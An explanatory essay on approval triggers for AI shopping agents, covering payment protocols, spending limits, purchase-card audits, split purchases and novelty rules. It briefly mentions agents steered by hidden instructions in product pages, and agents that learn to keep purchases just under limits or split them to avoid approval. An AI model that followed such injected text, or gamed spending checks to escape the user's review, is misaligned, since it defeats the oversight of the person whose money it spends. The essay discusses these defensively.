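# Pausing an AI agent's purchase when it looks new or unusual

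## How an agent pays and where a purchase can be paused

An AI shopping agent is a program, built on a large language model, that looks for goods, fills a cart and pays on a person's behalf. It needs a rule for when to stop and ask, because an agent that asks about every purchase saves its user little work, and one that never asks can spend a lot of money before anyone notices a mistake. A *pause* holds a purchase until the user approves or refuses it, and a *trigger* is a condition that causes a pause when a purchase meets it.

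The simplest trigger is a *fixed limit*, which pauses any purchase above a set amount, such as €100, whatever the user normally spends. Other triggers compare the purchase with the *baseline*, the record of past purchases. A *novelty trigger* fires when something about the new purchase, such as the merchant or the category, is absent from that record. An *anomaly trigger* fires when a measured value, usually the amount, is far from its usual range. A €150 grocery order is routine for a household of five and odd for someone living alone, and triggers based on the baseline can reflect that difference, while a fixed limit treats both orders the same. But these triggers can also pause purchases the user wants, since people deliberately buy new things from new shops, and miss purchases the user would regret, since many of those look ordinary.

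### From the request to the money

Suppose a shopper called Ilse makes about 25 purchases a month and has just started leaving them to an agent. Her baseline covers eight months of shopping, or 200 purchases, with a median price of €30. She asks the agent to order replacement cartridges for her kitchen water filter for under €40.

At this point only the agent software has her instructions. Its maker could have it ask a question straight away, such as which filter she means, but there is no purchase to approve yet. The agent then searches, reading product pages and reviews written by strangers. The shops see a visitor, which they may recognise as automated, and could turn it away. They cannot tell what else the agent read or why it chose one listing over another.

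The next stage is the cart, where the merchant totals the goods, tax and delivery. The merchant has the fullest view of the order, including every item, the stock, the address and Ilse's earlier orders from the same shop. It can't see what she buys elsewhere and may never have seen her request. The merchant can hold the order and ask for confirmation, and so can the agent software, which has both the cart and the original request.

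To pay, the agent needs a credential, either a card number or a token that stands in for one. The credential can come from a wallet, a service that stores the user's cards and can issue a number good for a single purchase. The wallet provider sees the amount, the seller, any description the agent sends, and everything Ilse has already bought through that wallet. This is a convenient point to pause the purchase because no money can move until the provider releases the credential.

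The merchant then submits the payment over the card network to the issuer, the bank behind the card, which authorises or declines it within seconds. The issuer sees the amount, the time, the merchant's name and line of business, and the other payments on the card, including those Ilse made in person. It does not usually see the contents of the cart. If the issuer is unsure, it can decline the payment or require a 3-D Secure check, in which the cardholder confirms the payment directly with the bank. The merchant later captures the funds, often when the parcel ships, and settlement moves the money between the banks. Until capture, the bank has only reserved the money, so the merchant can still cancel the order without issuing a refund.

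Each of these parties therefore has a different baseline. Ilse has paid her pharmacy by card for months, so her bank has a record of those purchases, but the wallet she installed last week has none. The same novelty trigger would fire at the wallet and not at the bank.

### Approving the cart, or signing constraints in advance

The Agent Payments Protocol, or AP2, is meant to let all these parties check what the user agreed to. Google announced it in September 2025 and has since contributed it to the FIDO Alliance, the industry body that promotes passkeys. Nishant Kaushik, the alliance's technology chief, describes it as a layer for coordinating around user authorisation.

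AP2 is built around the *mandate*, a signed record of what the user has authorised an agent to buy or pay. The current specification, AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, defines two kinds. A Checkout Mandate covers the goods and goes to the merchant. A Payment Mandate covers the money and goes to the credential provider (the wallet, in Ilse's case), the card network and the merchant's payment processor. A cryptographic fingerprint of the merchant's signed cart links the two, so any change to the cart after approval can be detected.

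In AP2's Human Present mode, Ilse sees the final cart and approves both it and the payment. The protocol's designers treat the agent as a potential attacker, and her approval screen must run on deterministic code without a language model.

In the Human Not Present mode, the user signs constraints in advance and then leaves. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* gives the example of two concert tickets near the main stage, for no more than $1,000, which the agent buys as soon as they go on sale. The agent first repeats back what it expects to buy, and the user confirms with a fingerprint or something similar. This creates an "open" mandate that works only with that agent's cryptographic key. Once the agent has found a cart that fits, it signs a "closed" mandate for that cart and presents both mandates. The merchant checks the cart against the constraints, and the wallet and the network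 check the payment. The constraints can be very narrow. A sample mandate in AP2's *Agent Authorization* covers one pair of shoes in one size from one named shop, and expires after an hour.

If the cart clearly breaks the mandate, the merchant returns an error that ends the attempt. If the merchant's software does not recognise a constraint or cannot check it, the software must count that constraint as failed, and it returns the error `unresolved_constraint`. This error lets the agent ask Ilse to approve the final cart herself, which switches the purchase from the second mode to the first. A merchant who is unsure what she wants can also require her to come back and confirm, and any party may raise a 3-D Secure challenge.

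So AP2 can pause a purchase when someone cannot complete a check. But a purchase that satisfies every constraint goes through even if it is unusual for Ilse, unless one of the parties chooses to challenge it. A draft submitted to the IETF, the body that develops internet standards, comes closer to describing a trigger. Its "hard" constraints are limits an agent may never exceed, while exceeding an "escalating" constraint returns the decision to the person. Novelty and anomaly triggers are escalating constraints.

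AP2 lets developers add their own constraint types, so a mandate could include a rule such as "ask me about new merchants". In a Checkout Mandate, the merchant would have to evaluate that rule, and Ilse is unlikely to want every shop to receive her purchase history. A Payment Mandate seems more suitable because the wallet or the network would evaluate the rule, and they already have some of that history.

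### What current products do by default

Link, the consumer wallet of the payments company Stripe, asks the customer to approve every purchase. Konrad (2026), in *Data*, reported in October that about 200 agents were using Link, so this default affects many products. Stripe's *Enable agents to spend* describes the procedure. The agent files a spend request with an amount and an explanation of at least 100 characters, and the customer approves or refuses it on the web or in the app. Link releases a one-time credential only after approval. A request expires if the customer doesn't answer within 30 minutes. If delivery charges raise the total, the agent must ask again. Link also caps spending per transaction, per day and per 30 days. These caps block a purchase outright instead of pausing it, so they are not triggers in the sense used here.

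The explanation is the weak spot in this arrangement. The agent writes it, and for a one-time card number the agent supplies the seller's name as well, so an agent that has misread a page passes the misreading on to the one person who could have caught it. (Where the seller takes Stripe's own payment tokens, Link works out the seller's identity itself.)

Stripe does not seem to regard constant approval requests as the final design. At the April 2026 launch, Dan Hill wrote in *Giving agents the ability to pay* that the company planned to let people set spending limits and choose when agents may act alone. Link's *Give your agent a wallet you control* advertises the option to approve a budget and leave the rest to the agent.

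Stripe lists Meta's personal agent Muse, which appeared in September 2026, among the agents that pay through Link. Muse also needs approval before completing a purchase, according to PPC Land's *Meta puts an AI agent that buys things inside WhatsApp*. A separate program, Sentinel, determines whether each action goes ahead, stops, or goes to the user. In Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026), Meta executives say Muse does not ask about everything because people who must approve every small action start approving by reflex. Meta treats purchases as sensitive actions.

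Mastercard chose the opposite default. *Mastercard and Visa want AI bots at checkout* (Sataua, 2026) describes a virtual card, also from September, that lets an agent buy without checking in each time. Cardholders who want more control can cap the spending, restrict the retailers or require approval. Amazon offers a third arrangement. In the version that Modern Retail's *Amazon’s shopping bot Rufus can now automatically buy products for you* describes, the user confirms a price condition once, the assistant automatically buys the item when the price falls far enough, and the user has 24 hours to cancel before the item ships.

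None of these defaults visibly uses purchase history, though Meta's description of Sentinel's criteria is fairly vague. The wider field looks similar. In *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, Wang, Li and Tian (2026) reviewed 21 agent systems in commercial use, including coding agents such as Claude Code and Cursor. Fifteen asked for approval while running. None adjusted its questions to the risk of the action. Much of the practical experience with novelty and anomaly triggers therefore has to come from elsewhere, chiefly card fraud departments and company purchasing.

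### Whether shoppers want the final say

Most shoppers say they want to approve an agent's purchases, though the share varies widely with the question. Sataua reports that 7% of US and UK fashion shoppers surveyed for ACI Worldwide, a payments company, would let an assistant buy without approval under conditions set beforehand. Forrester's *Consumers Aren’t Ready To Delegate Payments To AI Agents* reports that three-quarters of respondents were uncomfortable with an agent paying on its own, even if they could set limits and rules first. The logistics firm Radial found that 53% of respondents would require approval before any purchase, according to Chain Store Age's *Consumer use of Agentic AI shopping assistants lags interest*.

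Accenture's figures, also from Chain Store Age, suggest that people are more reluctant to let an agent pay than to let it choose. About 32% would let an agent make the final choice within set boundaries but would make the payment themselves, and 9% would let it complete the purchase too.

ConsumerAffairs' *Survey shows most Americans would trust AI to shop for them* (2026) reports a contrasting result. In a poll of more than 2,000 US consumers for the media agency Croud, 69% said they would let AI buy something without approving the individual transaction. That figure includes anyone who would let an agent reorder dishwasher tablets and nothing else, and such a person might well count as a no in ACI's fashion survey.

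Nearly all of these people were guessing, as only 6% of Radial's respondents had ever placed an order through an AI assistant. The surveys are decent evidence that new users will want to approve purchases, but weak evidence of what they will want after several months of doing so. Experience may change their preferences. In Accenture's survey, 31% said that a successful low-risk purchase, such as a reorder of household staples, would make them more comfortable with autonomous agents, provided there were safeguards and a way to correct mistakes.

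### What counts as a bad purchase, and how to score a trigger

A *bad purchase* is one the user would have refused if they had seen an accurate description of it, whatever the cause. Distinguishing the causes is useful because they leave different traces.

A thief who has copied Ilse's card number can shop without using her agent, so the agent's rules never run. Only her bank has a chance of noticing. A trigger in the agent or the wallet helps only if the thief has got into her account there.

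Agent error includes buying the wrong cartridge, placing the same order twice, or buying a pack of ten instead of one. Ilse often knows the shop, and the amount looks normal unless the mistake inflates the total. In an *induced purchase*, a third party's content or deception steers the agent into buying, for instance through an instruction hidden in a product page or through a fake shop. The merchant will often be new, but an attacker could also try to slip an extra item into an order from a familiar one.

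The last cause is a genuine seller who overcharges. Suppose the cartridges cost €38 and three other shops sell them for €22. The goods are right, and the price is under Ilse's €40 and close to her median. A comparison with other sellers' prices would expose this purchase, but nothing in her own history would.

To compare triggers it helps to count. Suppose that 10 purchases in 1,000 are bad and that some rule produces the following (made-up) result:

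| | Paused | Not paused | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Bad purchases | 6 | 4 | 10 |
| Wanted purchases | 99 | 891 | 990 |
| Total | 105 | 895 | 1,000 |

The *base rate*, the share of all purchases that are bad, is 1%. *Recall* is the share of bad purchases that the rule pauses, here 6 of 10, or 60%. The *false alarm rate* is the share of wanted purchases that it pauses, here 99 of 990, or 10%. *Precision* is the share of paused purchases that are bad, here 6 of 105, or a little under 6%. Precision is low because wanted purchases outnumber bad ones by 99 to 1.

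A single recall figure can also hide differences between types of bad purchase. The six bad purchases that the rule paused might all be induced ones from unknown shops, and the four it missed might all be overcharges. The rule would then have caught all of the induced purchases but none of the overcharges.

At Ilse's rate of 25 purchases a month, this rule would interrupt her two or three times a month. About three of her purchases a year would be bad, and the rule would pause roughly two of them. Link's default pauses every purchase, so it would ask her 25 questions a month and has a recall of 100%. But recall measures the share of bad purchases that are paused, and a pause prevents a bad purchase only if Ilse reads the question and refuses.

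## Fixed spending limits, approval matrices and split purchases

The easiest way to ask Ilse fewer than 25 questions a month is to ask only about expensive purchases. Suppose she sets a fixed limit of €100, and 12 of the 200 purchases in her baseline cost more than that. If she keeps shopping as before, the agent will interrupt her about three times every two months. With a limit of €200, perhaps 2 of the 200 would exceed it, so the agent would interrupt her once every four months. But it could then spend up to €200 on a mistaken purchase without asking her, instead of €100.

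### Limits per purchase, per day and per month

A limit per purchase caps the size of each mistake but not the number of mistakes. With a €100 limit, an agent could still spend €990 on ten orders of €99. Under daily and monthly limits, the wallet adds each new purchase to what the agent has already spent in that period and pauses the purchase if the total is too high. With limits of €100 per purchase, €200 per day and €1,200 per month, an agent that went badly wrong could not exceed any of these amounts without Ilse's approval.

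The effect of a spending limit depends on the period it covers. If a €200 daily limit resets at midnight, the agent can spend €200 at 23:55 and another €200 ten minutes later. A rolling period, which always covers the previous 24 hours, prevents this. Monthly limits have a different problem. If Ilse normally spends about €1,000 a month and sets the limit at €900, the agent will ask her about nearly everything it buys in the last few days of the month, although those purchases are no riskier than those in the first week.

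### Who has to sign: the approval matrix

Companies rarely set the same spending limit for everyone. An approval matrix is a table that shows who must approve spending, based on its amount and type. Larger amounts usually need approval from someone more senior.

The US government's purchasing rules contain a large public example. Federal employees make small purchases with a government purchase card, up to a ceiling called the micro-purchase threshold. A final rule in the Federal Register (2025) raised this threshold from $10,000 to $15,000 on 1 October 2025. The higher figure applies to goods. For services and construction the ceilings are $2,500 and $2,000, according to TIGTA's *Review of the IRS’s Purchase Card Violations Report and Status of Recommendations* (2026), an audit of the US tax agency, the IRS, by its inspector general. The next tier is the simplified acquisition threshold,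 below which officials can use a shorter purchasing procedure. It rose from $250,000 to $350,000 on the same day, as George Mason University's *FAROut September 15, 2025* (2025) explains. Leaving out some exceptions, the matrix looks like this:

| Type of spending | Cardholder buys, a supervisor reviews | Contracting officer, simplified procedure | Contracting officer, usually full procedure |
|---|---|---|---|
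| Goods | up to $15,000 | up to $350,000 | above $350,000 |
| Services | up to $2,500 | up to $350,000 | above $350,000 |
| Construction | up to $2,000 | up to $350,000 | above $350,000 |

Suppose a government office needs $9,000 worth of desks and a $3,000 printer repair. An employee with a card can buy the desks without collecting competing quotes if the price seems reasonable. The repair costs a third as much, but because it is a service, it has to go to a contracting officer, an official with written authority to sign government contracts.

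Agencies can also set lower limits for individual employees. At the National Archives in fiscal year 2024, most cardholders could spend up to $3,500 per purchase and a few could spend up to $5,000 or $10,000, according to NARA OIG's *Audit of NARA’s Purchase Card Program* (2025). The Archives' cards work only with sellers whose business type is on a standard list, but a cardholder can email the finance office to ask it to add a type. The auditors examined 24 purchases from added business types. For 19 of these purchases, the office had approved the addition without enough information to judge whether it was necessary. Each addition stayed on the card until someone removed it.

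So a matrix can route a question to the right person and still get a poor answer, and workload is one likely reason. The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) normally limits each approving official to 25 card accounts. VA OIG's *Fiscal Year 2023 Risk Assessment of VA’s Charge Card Program* (2024) identified 26 officials above that limit, whose cardholders made more than 240,800 transactions in a year. The average was over 9,000 per official, or roughly 37 every working day.

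The government has also come close to requiring approval for every purchase. In February 2025 the General Services Administration, which runs the card programme, cut the limits on the cards under its authority to $1, and its head took charge of approving increases. TIGTA reports that 158 IRS cardholders had an exemption by September, out of an average of 1,790.

Some designs for company agents use the same structure. In *Think Before You Act*, Bandara, Gore and colleagues (2026) describe purchasing agents for a supermarket chain that need human approval for orders above $10,000. In their example, the agent stops at a $45,000 order and a manager approves it. As written, though, the limit adds little, because another of their rules already requires human confirmation of every purchase order. They also have the language model check the rules, and they concede that it may reach different conclusions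 on different runs, whereas ordinary code would get the same answer every time it compared an order with the limit.

For Ilse, the type of spending is probably the most useful part of a matrix. She could allow €150 for groceries and €50 for electronics, and have the agent ask her before buying any subscription. Rank matters less in a household, although a teenager's agent might send its questions to a parent.

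### What fixed limits do well

A fixed limit works from the first purchase, when a new wallet has no history. Ilse also knows before she sends the agent off whether she will have to answer a question. Afterwards, she can check whether the agent obeyed the limit by sorting her payments by size. VA OIG staff could search 6.5 million card transactions for suspicious sums because they had a single threshold to search against. If the limit had depended on each cardholder's history, they would have had to work out what it was on the day of every purchase.

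A few large purchases also tend to account for much of the money. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, reported in *Governmentwide Purchase Cards* (2008) that purchases above the micro-purchase threshold, then $2,500, made up about 3% of card transactions and 44% of the dollars. By fiscal year 2014, the threshold was $3,000. About 5% of transactions and half of the spending were above it, based on figures in GAO's *Government Purchase Cards* (2017). A reviewer could therefore cover close to half of the money by looking at one purchase in 20 or 30. Household spending is probably less concentrated in large purchases, though a single item such as a sofa can cost more than a month of groceries.

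### What passes under the line

The drawback of a fixed limit is that every purchase below it goes through, however odd. In one case from GAO's 2008 audit, a postmaster used his government card to subscribe to two internet dating services. The charges came to about $1,100 over more than a year. His approving official did not notice them, even though they were the only charges on his monthly statements. No office could work with a per-purchase limit low enough to catch such small payments.

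Small charges can also add up to a serious loss. In another of GAO's cases, a tyre company charged a Forest Service card 91 times in about nine months, totalling $115,000. The charges averaged around $1,260, roughly half the threshold. The bank accepted disputes only within 60 days, so by the time anyone noticed, the cardholder could recover just $39,000. A monthly total for that supplier would probably have drawn attention much sooner.

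Fixed limits go out of date, too. The micro-purchase threshold started at $2,500 in the 1990s and rose to $3,000 in 2006 and $10,000 in 2017, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Misuse of Government Purchase Cards*. It also rose to $3,500 in 2015. US law requires a review of such thresholds every five years to account for inflation, but no such law requires Ilse to review hers.

A buyer who knows the limit can also keep purchases just below it. Economists look for this by counting contracts at each value. If nobody adjusts contracts to fit, the count should change smoothly across a threshold, so a pile-up just below it, called bunching, is a sign of manipulation. Palguta and Pertold (2017) studied a Czech reform that let public bodies choose which firms to invite to bid on contracts below certain new thresholds. Contracts bunched just below those thresholds, clearly in construction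 and services and less so in goods. Manipulated contracts were three times as likely to go to anonymous firms, which can hide their owners.

That is decent evidence that purchases just under a limit deserve more suspicion than purchases well below it, but people also have innocent reasons to avoid extra procedure. *Rules Versus Discretion in Public Procurement* (Carril, 2019) used a change in a US federal threshold to study the same behaviour and also found substantial bunching. It found that extra scrutiny above the threshold discouraged some purchases altogether, and that the contracts that received it turned out worse.

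A shopping agent could bunch its purchases just under a spending limit without any corrupt motive. If its maker trains it to finish tasks with few interruptions, it may learn to choose a €98 chair over a better one at €105. Sellers could also price goods just under the limit most agents use by default.

### Split purchases in government audits

A buyer whose order exceeds the limit can divide it into smaller orders that each fall below it, which is called a *split purchase*. The Federal Acquisition Regulation, the rulebook for US government buying, forbids splitting a purchase to avoid the requirements that apply above the micro-purchase threshold.

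Auditors define split purchases differently. The VA counts a purchase as split only if the cardholder divided it on purpose. TIGTA counts any series of purchases from one seller on one day that together exceed the cardholder's limit, whatever the reason. Anchorage has the broadest rule, which appears in the Anchorage Office of Internal Audit's *2024 Municipal Procurement Card Review* (2026). The city's card guide also forbids spreading a purchase over several days, sellers or cards, and treats tables, chairs, desks and file cabinets as a single purchase of furniture.

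The main audits measured rather different things:

| Audit | What the auditors examined | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| GAO, 2008 | Random sample of 96 purchases over $50 | An estimated 41% lacked proper authorisation or independent receipt |
| GAO, 2008 | Random sample of 96 purchases over $2,500 | An estimated 48% failed the same two tests |
| GAO, 2017 | Random sample of 300 micro-purchases | An estimated 22% had incomplete approval documents |
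| VA OIG, 2024 | All 6.5 million purchases in a year | 12,144 potential splits |
| NARA OIG, 2025 | 49 high-risk purchases | 1 split |
| TIGTA, 2026 | IRS violation records for six months with 9,478 purchases | 6 violations, 5 of them splits |
| Anchorage Office of Internal Audit, 2026 | Purchases the auditors picked from a year with 40,834 transactions | At least 18 splits |

The high percentages from GAO are not rates of splitting. They show how often an agency could not prove that someone had authorised a purchase, or that someone other than the cardholder had received the goods. Authorisation was missing for 15% of purchases in general and for 35% of those over $2,500, which is discouraging, since the larger purchases are the ones a limit is supposed to send to a second person. (The test was also stricter for them, because they required competing quotes or a reason for not having any.)

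Missing paperwork also doesn't mean that the purchase itself was bad. The General Services Administration made this objection to the 2008 audit, and the later audit gives it some support. GAO estimated that 22% of micro-purchases had incomplete approval documents but found little evidence of improper or fraudulent buying among them.

The true rate of splitting is unclear. The IRS confirmed about one case per 1,900 purchases, but it presumably missed some. Potential splits made up 0.73% of the VA's transactions and 3.43% of its spending, but the inspectors did not check whether any were genuine. The Archives and Anchorage auditors chose purchases that looked suspicious, so their results cannot be used to estimate a rate.

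Individual cases show more about how people split purchases. A Department of Agriculture employee bought a Toyota Land Cruiser with three cheques, two for $25,000 and one for $7,811, because the cheques had a printed limit of $25,000. In Anchorage, a cardholder with a $2,500 limit paid a $4,165 invoice in two equal payments. Cardholders there told the auditors they had thought splitting was allowed if the payments fell on different days or the items had different uses.

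Cardholders can also start splitting purchases when their usual way of buying is no longer available. VA OIG's *Review of Potential Misuse of Purchase Cards* (2017) examined one regional network's orders for restroom supplies. The inspectors found no splitting while a supply contract was in force. After it expired, cardholders made 18 split purchases worth about $73,000.

### How auditors find splits

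Auditors usually look for split purchases by searching card records for several payments to the same supplier, within a short period, that total more than the limit. In 2008 GAO searched for purchases by one cardholder from one seller on one day. The VA OIG search included purchases from any seller and flagged cardholders whose purchases on a single day totaled more than $10,000. This catches a purchase split between two sellers, but it also flags cardholders who made several unrelated purchases that day.

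Neither search would reliably have caught Anchorage's largest example. Four employees of one department spent $37,813.51 on drones and accessories in 13 transactions over about ten days. To find this automatically, the auditors would have had to search over a longer interval and across different cards, and both changes would also flag more ordinary shopping.

Anchorage's managers responded that their card administrator would look for suspected splits above $5,000. This is another fixed limit, and the $4,165 invoice would fall below it.

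Some matches are fairly innocent. At the Archives, one employee with a $5,000 limit made payments of $3,209.77 and $2,584.94 to the same company, one minute apart. The payments covered one truck to collect items from two places in Los Angeles. The employee may well have thought of this as two jobs, but the payments were for the same invoice and totaled $5,794.71, so the auditors counted them as a split purchase.

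FEDweek's *Federal Manager's Daily Report* describes a VA cardholder who bought 16 hospital bed cables for about $2,900, then bought 16 more from the same seller 22 minutes later. The auditors treated this as a split purchase. If an agent had done it, an accidental duplicate order might be the more likely explanation. Ilse would want to be asked in either case, so the trigger does not need to distinguish between them.

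### A rolling total for an agent

Auditors search for splits after the money has gone. An agent's wallet can run the same search before each payment:

- Take the price of the new purchase.
- Add all earlier purchases in the same group, within the last *W* days, that the user has not yet seen.
- Pause the purchase if the total is above the limit *L*.

The group is the set of purchases that the rule treats as belonging together, such as everything from one shop. Suppose Ilse sets *L* at €100 and *W* at seven days, and asks her agent to buy four garden chairs at €45 each. The shop has only two in stock on Monday.

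| Day | Order from the garden shop | Price | Rolling total | Result |
|---|---|---:|---:|---|
| Monday | Two chairs | €90 | €90 | Goes through |
| Wednesday | Two more chairs | €90 | €180 | Pauses, and Ilse approves |
| Friday | Cushions | €25 | €25 | Goes through |
| Sunday | Parasol | €80 | €105 | Pauses |

A limit per purchase would have let all four orders through. On Wednesday, the question should show Ilse both orders and their total of €180, because "two chairs, €90" would leave out the total she needs to judge. Once she has seen it, the running total should restart from zero. Otherwise even a €1 packet of screws would cause a pause until Monday's order was a week old. With the restart, the orders from that shop that she hasn't seen never total more than €100 in any seven days.

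This rule would annoy her at the supermarket. If she orders €55 of groceries twice a week, every second order brings the total to €110, and she gets about four extra questions a month about food she always buys. She could set a higher limit for that shop or shorten the window to one day, as most of the auditors do. But a one-day window would let the second pair of chairs through on Wednesday.

The wallet's total should also include orders that the shop has accepted but not yet charged. If the agent submits two orders at once, the wallet must reserve the first amount before it checks the second, or it will check each order as if it were the only one. If Ilse has two wallets, neither records the full total. Anchorage's drone purchases were hard to spot for the same reason, because they were split across four cards.

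Agents will probably often split orders without trying to avoid a limit. A voucher may work only once per order, part of the stock may be in another warehouse, or each item may be cheaper at a different shop. Agents may also split orders to stay under a limit, and Agentic Commerce Bench, a benchmark for shopping agents, includes payments split this way. A rolling total treats both cases alike, so nobody has to prove what the agent intended. But a separate total for each shop will miss an order split between shops, and a limit on all of Ilse's spending has to be high enough to leave room for her groceries.

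The agent software has an advantage here because it can identify which orders belong to the same request. It can add up the whole plan before it buys anything and request Ilse's approval once, for four chairs for €180. This also keeps her from being left with two chairs if she refuses on Wednesday. But it depends on the agent reporting its plan honestly, so the wallet should still keep its own total.

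## First-time merchants and unusual categories

A €38 order from a fake shop gets past all of Ilse's spending limits, but either of two novelty triggers might catch it. The merchant rule pauses a purchase if the merchant is not in the baseline. The category rule pauses a purchase if the baseline contains nothing in the same category. Neither rule depends on the amount, so a €4 phone cable from a new shop causes a pause and a €400 order from a familiar one does not.

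The baseline should contain only purchases that Ilse approved or was content to keep. If refused purchases counted too, the agent could go back to a shop the day after she refused a purchase there, and the rule would treat the shop as familiar.

### What counts as the same merchant

A bank often has little more than a short name to tell it whether two payments went to the same merchant. Visa's data manual (2025) allows 25 characters for the name. The merchant's bank has to abbreviate anything longer, so New York Home Hardware Distributors could appear as either NY HOME HARDWARE DISTR. or NEW YORK HOME HDW DISTR. According to Visa's *Standards Reminders for Merchant Name Descriptor Field*, issuers should then pass the name on unchanged, because customers may otherwise not recognise their own purchases.

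The field can also hold things other than the merchant's name:

| What the field contains | Example | Problem for the merchant rule |
|---|---|---|
| Chain and branch number | BIG BRAND PETROL #322 | Every branch looks new |
| Merchant and order number | FILTERSHOP*84613 | Every order looks new |
| Payment facilitator and seller | PAYCO*GREEN BAKERY | Sellers look alike if the software ignores everything after the asterisk |
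| Marketplace alone | BIGMARKET | All its sellers look alike |

A payment facilitator is a company that handles card payments for many small sellers. Visa's format puts an asterisk before an order number and also before the name of a facilitator's seller, so no simple clean-up rule works for both. If software keeps the text after the asterisk, it will ask Ilse about every order from FilterShop, but if it drops that text, it will treat a fake shop as familiar because she once bought bread through the same facilitator. For online purchases, the field that normally holds the merchant's city is a better clue because it must contain a phone number, web address or email address instead.

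Visa describes a merchant as whoever the customer believes is selling. By that test a franchised restaurant counts as part of its chain, which seems fine for Ilse's purposes if the chain's head office settles complaints. Marketplaces are harder because Visa lets them put only their own names on payments, even when the site shows each seller's name beside the goods. Ilse's bank then can't tell a seller she has used for years from one that joined yesterday, but the agent software can if it read the listing correctly.

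Exact matching, though crude, works best against lookalike web addresses, which differ from a real shop's by a letter or a hyphen. It treats the imitation as new and pauses the purchase. Software that ignores small differences in order to group a chain's branches may let the imitation through. Ilse may also approve the purchase if the question says only that the shop is new, because she remembers buying from the real shop, so the question should show her both addresses.

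### How coarse the category codes are

Card networks sort merchants with a four-digit merchant category code. The code normally describes the merchant's largest line of business by sales, not what the customer bought. If Ilse's agent buys a television from a supermarket, her bank sees a grocery purchase.

Some codes are even broader. Direct marketing codes are based on how a merchant sells, such as by catalogue or telephone, so they can cover merchants selling anything. Codes ending in 99 mostly cover miscellaneous businesses. Other codes are very narrow, because many airlines, hotel chains and car hire firms have their own. Visa's April 2025 edition, for example, added code 3169 for Riyadh Air. A rule that compared raw codes would treat Ilse's first flight with each of these airlines as a new category. It would also separate petrol she paid for at the pump from a sandwich she bought inside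 the same station, because automated pumps have their own code.

A wallet can fix much of this by grouping the codes into 20 or 30 household categories. But the merchant or the agent software would have to classify each item to detect the television. Finer categories also mean more first purchases in a category, and so more pauses.

Codes can also be wrong on purpose. Visa's *Payment Facilitator and Marketplace Risk Guide* (2021) describes payment firms that miscode gambling because it is lucrative, and illicit businesses that take payments through a front company.

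The category rule works best when a purchase is out of character for the buyer. Dating services have their own category code, so when the postmaster charged two of them to a government card, his first payment would have triggered the rule, however small it was. If the question had gone to his supervisor, the subscriptions would probably have ended then.

Some evidence suggests that spending outside an agent's usual field is hard to detect. In *Agentic Commerce Bench*, Srivastava and Paul (2026) simulated agents that buy online services and ran a set of fraud detectors over their payments. The detectors flagged 6.5% of honest sessions, 3% of sessions with an out-of-category purchase, and 6% of sessions with a substituted payee. These figures are imprecise because there were only about 30 sessions of each type. The detectors also combined several checks on prices and behaviour, so the result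 is only weak evidence about a trigger based on novelty alone.

### How often the merchant rule interrupts

The number of pauses a month is the chance that Ilse's next purchase comes from a merchant she has never used, multiplied by her 25 purchases. Statisticians call this chance the missing mass. The usual estimate comes from the codebreaker Alan Turing and his assistant I. J. Good, who published it in 1953. As *The Missing Mass Problem* (2011) sets it out, the Good–Turing estimate is

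P(new) ≈ n₁ / n

where *n* is the number of purchases in the baseline and *n₁* is the number of merchants that appear in it exactly once. Suppose Ilse's 200 purchases include 40 from merchants she used only once. The estimate is 40/200, or 20%, which makes five pauses a month.

The number of merchants Ilse has used only once helps estimate how likely her next purchase is to be from a new merchant. Suppose each of her 200 purchases is written on a slip of paper and one slip is drawn at random. Its merchant will be missing from the other 199 slips only if Ilse used it once, which is true of 40 of the 200 slips. If her habits are stable, her next purchase compares to her baseline as the drawn slip does to the other 199, so the chance that it is from a new merchant is about 40 in 200.

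The algebra gives the same answer. Let *pⱼ* be the chance that Ilse picks merchant *j* on any one occasion. The chance that merchant *j* appears exactly once in *n* purchases is n·pⱼ(1 − pⱼ)ⁿ⁻¹. Summing over all merchants gives the expected value of *n₁*, and dividing by *n* leaves

Σ pⱼ(1 − pⱼ)ⁿ⁻¹

which is exactly the expected chance of meeting a new merchant after *n* − 1 purchases. The baseline has *n* purchases rather than *n* − 1, so the estimate is slightly too high on average, by half a percentage point at most for Ilse.

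Chance variation matters more. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) puts the worst-case mean squared error for *n* purchases between 0.608/*n* and 0.618/*n*. For 200 purchases, the typical error is up to 5.6 percentage points, so Ilse should expect roughly four to six pauses a month.

All of this assumes that each purchase is independent of the last. *Just Wing It* (2024), which studies sequences where each item depends on the one before, says that much of the theory makes the same assumption. But purchases often depend on earlier ones. When Ilse redoes her kitchen, she may use six new merchants in two weeks and then none for a month, so the pauses will come in bunches. The estimate will also be too low if her agent searches more widely than she did.

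The rate also depends on what counts as a merchant. Suppose 50 of the 200 purchases were on one marketplace, which so far counts as a single familiar merchant. If the wallet counts each seller there separately, and Ilse bought from 30 of them only once, *n₁* rises from 40 to 70 and the rate becomes 35%, or nearly nine pauses a month.

Even five questions a month is a lot for what the rule catches. Ilse would get 60 questions a year, and she makes about three bad purchases in that time. Even if all three were from new merchants, the other 57 questions would be about things she wanted. The rule would also miss every wrong cartridge, duplicate order and overcharge from a shop she already uses.

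### The same sum for categories

Suppose the 200 purchases fall into 25 categories, six of which appear only once. The Good–Turing estimate is then 6/200, or 3%, and the category rule would pause about nine purchases a year instead of 60.

The category rule has a lower rate than the merchant rule because many merchants share a category. A restaurant Ilse has never tried is a new merchant in a familiar category. As long as each merchant has only one category, the category rule's rate can never be higher. If a category appears only once, the merchant behind that purchase also appears only once, so there are at least as many one-off merchants as one-off categories.

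When the software classifies shops, a new category always comes with a new merchant, so adding the category rule to the merchant rule produces no extra pauses. The combination is useful only when the software classifies goods instead, as with the television from the supermarket. Used alone, the category rule causes far fewer pauses, but it doesn't stop a purchase from a fake shop that sells water filters if Ilse has bought household goods before.

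### What card records show

Ilse's numbers are invented, but card records suggest they are plausible. *The predictability of consumer visitation patterns* (Krumme, Llorente and colleagues, 2013) studied tens of thousands of accounts from a North American and a European bank. It kept only accounts with 50 to 120 purchases a month, at 10 to 50 different merchants. The median customer of the North American bank used 64 merchants in six months, and the median customer of the European bank used 101 in 11 months.

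The merchant rule fires once per merchant, so someone who started with an empty baseline would have had about ten pauses a month. That is very roughly 8% to 21% of purchases, given the range of purchases a month. Some of those pauses come from the first purchase at a regular shop, so the rate should fall as the baseline fills up. However, the study left out anyone who bought as little as Ilse. Her 20% is probably high for a heavy card user, but her five new merchants a month looks reasonable.

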